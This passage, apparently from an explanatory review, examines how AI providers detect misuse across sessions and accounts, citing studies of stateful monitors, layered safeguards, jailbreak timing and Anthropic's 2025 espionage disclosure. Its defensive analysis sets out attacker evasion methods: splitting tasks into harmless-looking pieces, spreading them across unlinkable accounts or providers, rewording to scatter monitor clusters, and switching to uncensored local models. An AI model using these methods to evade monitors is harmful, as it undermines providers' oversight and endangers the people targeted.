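An entry in the record becomes 1 once any session has produced that component, and it stays 1. Magnet flags the user when the record contains a chosen fraction of the components for any one attack. If the publisher lists the seven alibis and sets the fraction at 60%, the reader reaches 57% with the fourth alibi and is flagged at the fifth, which brings the total to 71%. Fifty sessions of small talk in between wouldn't change the percentage, and neither would asking about the same guest twice.

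This stops attackers from waiting for old evidence to fade, but it also lets evidence build up against honest users. A web developer who builds login pages and automates emails could slowly fill much of a phishing checklist. Experts also have to anticipate each attack, and Isak and Dressman don't claim to cover new ones. Like the monitor with a 30-request memory, Magnet needs all of the attacker's sessions to carry the same user ID.

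### Comparing requests across accounts

If an attacker changes accounts, the provider can still look for similarities between the requests. This idea comes from image classification, where an attacker without access to a classifier's internals can try to fool it by sending many slightly altered copies of a picture and learning from each result. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes detecting this process rather than the individual pictures. Its detector stores queries and flags new ones that are unusually similar to earlier ones. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), the detector starts checking only after it has stored a minimum number of queries.

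The provider has to decide how similar queries must be before it flags them. A loose standard catches more attacks but also flags people who happen to send similar pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. Attackers later adapted to defences of this kind and defeated several of them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) discusses some of the attackers' methods.

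Repetition against a chatbot resembles the attack on image classifiers, because the attacker sends many versions of one request. Decomposition is harder to detect by looking for similar requests, because its parts can be about different subjects. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) argues that the parts still share subtle features because they serve the same goal.

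In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

To test monitors against such attacks, Brown and colleagues built an automated attacker for cybersecurity exercises. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and gave disguised subtasks to copies of GPT-5.2 without revealing the overall aim. On a set of difficult exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with this help. The tests treat each copy as if it were used from a different account.

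The team first ran an ordinary monitor, a language model that judges each request using only the context it belongs to. It caught essentially every attack at modest false positive rates when all the subtasks were in one context, but only 20% when they were spread over separate contexts. The monitor and its instructions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from spreading out the subtasks.

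Their new monitor adds a step that compares accounts:

1. A language model gives each request a suspicion score, using only its own context.
2. The system converts the context into a list of numbers, e_t, that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar group of earlier contexts from all users. If no group is similar enough, it starts a new one.
3. If the request looks suspicious or the group has accumulated enough suspicious contexts, another language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

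The system measures similarity by e_t · c_j, where c_j is the centre of group j. Comparing a request with a few thousand centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every stored conversation. The language model in the last step runs so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

Suppose seven readers each ask where a different guest was at midnight, or one reader asks all seven questions from separate accounts. Each question gets a low score, but all seven probably end up in the same group, where the second language model can read them together.

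The team hid attacks among harmless conversations, mostly from coding assistants, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of the harmful requests in it.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One context at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Compares accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
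| 100 | One context at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts caught roughly 10 percentage points more attacks for a similar number of false alarms, and caught attacks about 30% sooner. The gain is useful but smaller than one might expect after the 20% result, because a distributed attack involves many requests and, under this way of counting, the ordinary monitor needs to refuse only one of them.

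The refusals would be hard to accept in a real service. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks also probably make up far less than 1% of real conversations, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A provider could reduce the harm to users by sending suspicious groups to offline review instead of refusing requests immediately.

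Six red teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and groups. They produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. By changing their vocabulary, they could scatter an attack over several groups and delay its detection, so the final version examines several related groups at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor flagged all 29 sessions in which a red teamer split a task within one conversation, and 82% of the 644 sessions in which a red teamer tried to manipulate the second language model through the text it read.

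It also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, because the red teamers reused variants of the same attack even after changing user IDs. This suggests that comparing accounts may be most reliable when attackers repeat themselves. Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise each part can still complete some of a task.

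### Who is behind the accounts?

A provider can also try to connect accounts through payment details, internet addresses or patterns of use. If it recognised 90% of the attacker's 100 new accounts and closed them before their first message, the chance of success in the earlier example would fall from 45% to about 6%. If it recognised all 100 but left them open and counted their flags in one shared record, the third flag would close every account, and the chance would return to 0.6%.

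Linking sessions or accounts by mistake can make unrelated users look like one attacker. For example, students in a university residence may share an internet address. If seven of them each ask about a different guest, a monitor that treats them as one person finds a complete set of alibis. Links based on weak evidence are therefore better used to start a review than to add up scores automatically.

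Identity checks make each new account harder to open. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues compare these checks with the rules that require banks to verify their customers, and suggest that rapid switching between accounts may itself look unusual. They also cite the espionage case as evidence that banning accounts can work, although Anthropic didn't specify how the attackers spread their activity across identities. But checks deter honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and an attacker may use somebody else's access. One operator in the Talos logs tried to use AI models through another service's gateway but didn't have enough credit. Such a gateway can hide its users from the model's provider, as can another company's app.

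An attacker can also divide a task among companies, since several offer capable models. If two companies ran chatbots for the detective novel, the reader could get three alibis from each, and neither company would have enough evidence to recognise the plan. Isak and Dressman kept all the subtasks of an attack within one model family, but note that choosing the weakest model for each subtask might work better.

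Companies could share information about banned accounts and known attack patterns without exchanging whole conversations. This would help against someone who takes a known jailbreak from one service to the next. It would do little against the reader with three alibis from each chatbot, because neither company has anything suspicious to report. To find that reader, the companies would have to pool ordinary conversations, and the privacy objections to offline analysis would then apply on a larger scale. An innocent user wrongly banned by one company could also be banned by all the others.

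No provider can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. Fairly modest further training can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. When a model refused to help one attacker in the Talos logs, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. Attackers who still need a stronger hosted model can plan the task and combine the answers locally, as in the 2025 benchmark, so the provider never receives the harmful request itself.

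How much a provider's monitoring can prevent then depends on how much its model adds to what the attacker already has. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open models in the attacker's role. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3-235B answered 73% alone and 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. With GPT-5 it stayed at 73%, although a test of only 50 questions could have missed a difference of several points. On these questions, a perfect monitor for Gemini 2.5 would have lowered the score of an attacker who had Qwen3-235B by about 12 percentage points, and a perfect monitor for GPT-5 would have lowered it by little or nothing.

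## Is there evidence that the two together beat either alone?

No published study appears to have run the comparison that could answer this question. A provider would run four versions of one service: without monitoring, with real-time scoring only, with offline analysis only, and with both. The same adaptive attackers would try to break each version. The provider would allow the same number of false alarms in each monitored version and close accounts as it normally does. The nearest published studies leave out offline analysis, disable action against accounts, or have no comparison group.

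### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would let real-time blocks count towards closing an account, just as offline flags do. Otherwise it would credit offline analysis with the effect of bans.

Suppose each attacker makes up to 100 attempts, the chatbot would answer all of them if nothing stopped it, and the provider closes an account at the third flag. Offline analysis flags half of all attempts. The real-time monitor blocks 90% of an ordinary attacker's attempts, but another attacker has found a wording it never detects. If errors are independent, the attackers in this invented example get the following average numbers of harmful answers.

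| Version | Ordinary attacker | Attacker with the undetected wording |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100 | 100 |
| Real-time scoring only | 0.3 | 100 |
| Offline analysis only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 0.3 | 6 |

The combination does about as well against each attacker as the better of the two monitors, so it does well against both. With equal numbers of each kind of attacker, an attacker gets about 3 answers on average against both monitors, 6 against offline analysis alone and 50 against real-time scoring alone. The result of a real experiment would therefore depend on which attackers took part. If offline analysis also missed the second attacker's wording, that attacker would get all 100 answers whichever monitors were used.

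Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of sessions can wrongly flag up to 2% together. To keep the total at 1%, the provider would have to raise their thresholds, and each would then catch fewer attacks. A single total can also hide frequent refusals of harmless requests that ask for the same things as an attack. If these make up 1% of harmless traffic, a defence could refuse half of them and still have an overall refusal rate of only 0.5%. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits refusals to 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests.

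The experiment would also need to measure what happens after the first success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes giving red teamers a representative set of harmful requests and plotting how many each person fulfils against the time spent. A provider could compare these curves across the four versions. In the proposal, however, the developer assesses account bans separately and adjusts the curves afterwards, so the result depends on assumptions about how attackers would respond to a ban.

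### Studies that run part of it

Sun and colleagues come closest to a comparison with false alarms held equal. They built 91 harmful tasks for decomposition attacks, which split a task into pieces requested separately, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They tested ten defences, including some that take earlier requests into account. The attacker could send each request from an identity that the provider couldn't link to the others.

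All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits on refusals. On kinds of task the defences hadn't seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second. The test is severe because bans do little to stop an attacker with an endless supply of new identities. It also didn't cover offline analysis, since every defence had to decide before the user received the reply.

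Offline analysis of the same requests wouldn't necessarily have done better. Sun and colleagues prove that the provider's records can be identical whether or not several accounts pool their answers. The publisher of the detective novel could study the requests for any length of time and still not know whether seven accounts belong to seven readers or one. It would need other evidence, such as a reliable link between the accounts.

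Other studies compare fewer of the four versions. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's real-time systems only with each other. Brown and colleagues found that comparing requests across accounts helps against distributed attacks but "does not solve" them.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, help to explain why a provider might want two kinds of monitor. They tested monitors on 582 decomposition attacks against AI agents, and on a version of each attack with harmless requests mixed in. They recorded whether and when a monitor flagged each attack. A flag was well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that achieved the attacker's goal.

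The table shows results with Gemma 4, an open model, as the monitor. The thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | Attacks flagged at any point | Attacks with a well-timed first flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Reads the conversation and rates the overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Reads the conversation and rates the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
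| Extracts suspicious passages, then rates them | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that flagged the most attacks had the worst timing, almost always because it flagged them too early. Many of these early flags fell on the user message just before the well-timed period began, so the benchmark's strict definition makes the monitor's timing look worse than it probably is. This monitor could suit offline analysis, because a reviewer reading stored conversations mainly needs to know whether an attack occurred. The last two monitors look better for real-time use, where a monitor has to act at the right moment. But Pramod and colleagues tested each monitor separately, so their results don't show how well a pair would work. They also chose the thresholds on the test data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the share of well-timed flags for decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points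 on average.

The benchmark also contains copies of the attacks in which the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that rate its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, which makes sense for blocking because there is nothing left to block. But a refused request for something harmful is still evidence about the user, so the same flags can be useful to the part of a combined system that handles account action.

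### A student project with five layers

*Adaptive Defenses for LLMs*, a student project proposal from Tufts University, adds monitoring of the whole conversation to a filter that scores each message. One addition tracks whether the model's replies are becoming more dangerous, another looks for suspicious requests and replies that rise together, and a third compares the opening messages with known attacks. A fourth inserts a safety reminder into the conversation when the system detects escalation, so that the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text works against the attacker.

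The student tested the design on 25 attacks and published the results in a blog post. Fifteen attacks came from SafeMTData, and ten were Crescendo attacks generated for the project. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the attacker, Llama 3.1 8B was the target, and Claude Haiku judged the outcome.

| Attacks | Message filter alone | Any of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData (15) | 33% | 47% |
| Crescendo (10) | 20% | 30% |

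The post describes the first result as a 40% improvement, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to two more attacks caught. The second result amounts to one more. The combined system also couldn't have caught fewer attacks than the filter, because a flag from any layer counted as a catch. Judging whether the extra layers were worth having would require knowing how many harmless conversations they flagged, which the post doesn't report.

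The layers affected one another. Llama's own refusals kept the replies from becoming harmful, so the monitor that tracked the replies detected none of the attacks. The system inserted 12 safety reminders, but the test can't show whether they prevented any harmful content, because the attacks weren't obtaining any. The post mentions interactions between the sophistication of an attack, the model's refusals and the defence, but doesn't measure them separately. Attacks that posed as academic or regulatory work evaded every layer.

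The project shows that one person can build such a system with small models and make it intervene during a conversation. It provides weak evidence that combining layers helps and no evidence about offline analysis, because the live test scored conversations as they happened. Nobody has reviewed it as a scientific paper. Even according to the proposal, an attacker who knew about the layers could design messages to evade all of them.

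### When extra layers don't help

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested layering much more thoroughly, though again only with real-time defences. If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two monitors that each miss 10%, the example used earlier for Anthropic's probe and classifier, would together let 5.5% through if ρ were 0.5, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

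Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The safeguards included a classifier for prompts and replies, two probes, and a filter that blocks improbable text. An automated attacker searched for prompts that would get past each safeguard alone and several together.

None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together reduced attack success to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Separate tests of the safeguards had suggested that the six together would reduce it to 47%. Adding the seventh safeguard, the classifier, reduced attack success to 2.3%, but the classifier alone reduced it to 3%, a difference of two attempts in 300.

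Refusals of harmless prompts rose much faster. The best of the six safeguards refused 20% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, and all six together refused 82%. With all seven, the figure was 83%, including 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. This happened partly because two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, which affects the others. The comparison would therefore fall far short of the requirement that false positives be equal.

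Offline analysis avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the reply. It can also use evidence that no real-time layer has, such as the user's next message. These are good reasons to expect that adding it to real-time scoring would help more than adding another real-time filter, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test that. Their clearest lesson for such a test is to attack the complete system, because estimates based on separate tests were too optimistic in all five cases where the data could reveal a difference.

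### From ten minutes to seven hours

Tests of commercial systems cover complete defences and rarely measure each part separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second. The first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness and got the model to comply with 98% of the harmful requests. The second was new and more complex, and got the model to comply with 89%.

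The increase in effort is roughly fortyfold, but it can't be credited to one layer. Several companies had also trained their models to refuse more reliably, added real-time monitors, and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. The institute doesn't name the two systems, and it found large differences between companies, with two other recent models taking 30 minutes and five hours. The 10-minute result also depended on an attack that was already public. Fixing that one weakness could have increased the time considerably without any other change to the system.

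Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". He attributes the improvement mainly to investment in targeted defences, such as separate classifiers and additional training, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A comparison within a single model supports this. The experts needed about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Because the model was the same, general capability can't explain the difference, but better training or better monitors could.

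The measure also leaves out most of what offline analysis is for. Timing ends when the experts have a working jailbreak, but offline analysis may help operators find that jailbreak in use the next day, close the account and collect examples for retraining. A system with excellent offline analysis could therefore get the same time as one with none.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* concluded that defences judging single interactions also need monitoring across traffic. Its test accounts were exempt from bans, but the institute expects that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The test therefore resembles the real-time-only arm of the missing comparison, with account action switched off. It gives providers a strong reason to add offline analysis, but does not measure how much protection they would gain.

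### An espionage campaign against about 30 targets

The best-documented case from real use is the 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split their operation into small tasks for Claude Code that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

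This hid the campaign long enough for it to begin. Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, in mid-September 2025. Its staff then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as they identified them and notifying affected organisations. They found that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in mainly to approve important decisions. Part of the evidence was the pace of the requests, at times several operations per second, which a classifier that reads one message can't measure.

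The investigation also confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which were discovered too late to prevent. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and to investigate distributed attacks better. It doesn't report how many similar attacks the improved classifiers have stopped.

The case supports combining the two approaches, because the attack was visible in the pattern of tasks over time but hidden in the individual tasks. But Anthropic doesn't say whether an automated real-time system or a later review raised the first alarm, or how long the campaign had been running by then. The ten days are the length of the investigation, not the time Anthropic took to detect the attack.

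Such cases can't give a success rate, because nobody can count the campaigns that stayed undetected. A report of one discovered campaign would look the same whether Anthropic detects every such campaign or only one in ten, in which case there were probably about ten.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Researchers can at least count the attacks in a test set, but the results may not hold once attackers respond to the defence. Suppose a test set contains several types of attack. The monitor's recall is

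Σ q_i · r_i

where q_i is the share of attacks that belong to type i, and r_i is the monitor's recall for that type. In a fixed set, the shares never change. An adaptive attacker changes them by moving to whichever type the monitor detects least often.

Suppose a test set contains ten equally common ways of asking the detective chatbot for the thief's name. A monitor that always detects nine of them and never detects the tenth has a recall of 90%, and so does a monitor that has a 90% chance of detecting any attempt. If an attacker discovers the tenth way and uses only that, the first monitor's recall falls to zero while the second's stays at 90%. Results on the fixed test set show this difference only if they give recall separately for each way of asking.

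In an extreme real example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts that ended in an unnatural string of characters and none of 100 fluently written ones. Their classifier blocked at least 96% of each set, but its strength also depended on the attacker. One automated search succeeded against it 3% of the time, while another, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first's search budget. The results of an adaptive test therefore also apply only to the attackers tested, and others may do better.

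Stored conversations also can't show how an attacker would react to a block, a weakness shared by OpenAI's simulation of its o3 monitor. For the same reason, they can't test account action. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary.

Sun and colleagues found that an attacker with a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time. An attacker that learned from whether the service allowed or blocked each request, with no other information about the defence, succeeded 99.4% of the time.

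Adaptive tests can also make a defence look worse than it is in practice. If retries and new identities are free, or if the testers' accounts are exempt from bans, offline analysis loses one of its main ways to help. In a fair test, attackers would have to pay for new accounts and lose them when caught, and the test would have to run long enough for the provider to find a jailbreak and retrain its classifier. That could take weeks for each of the four versions.
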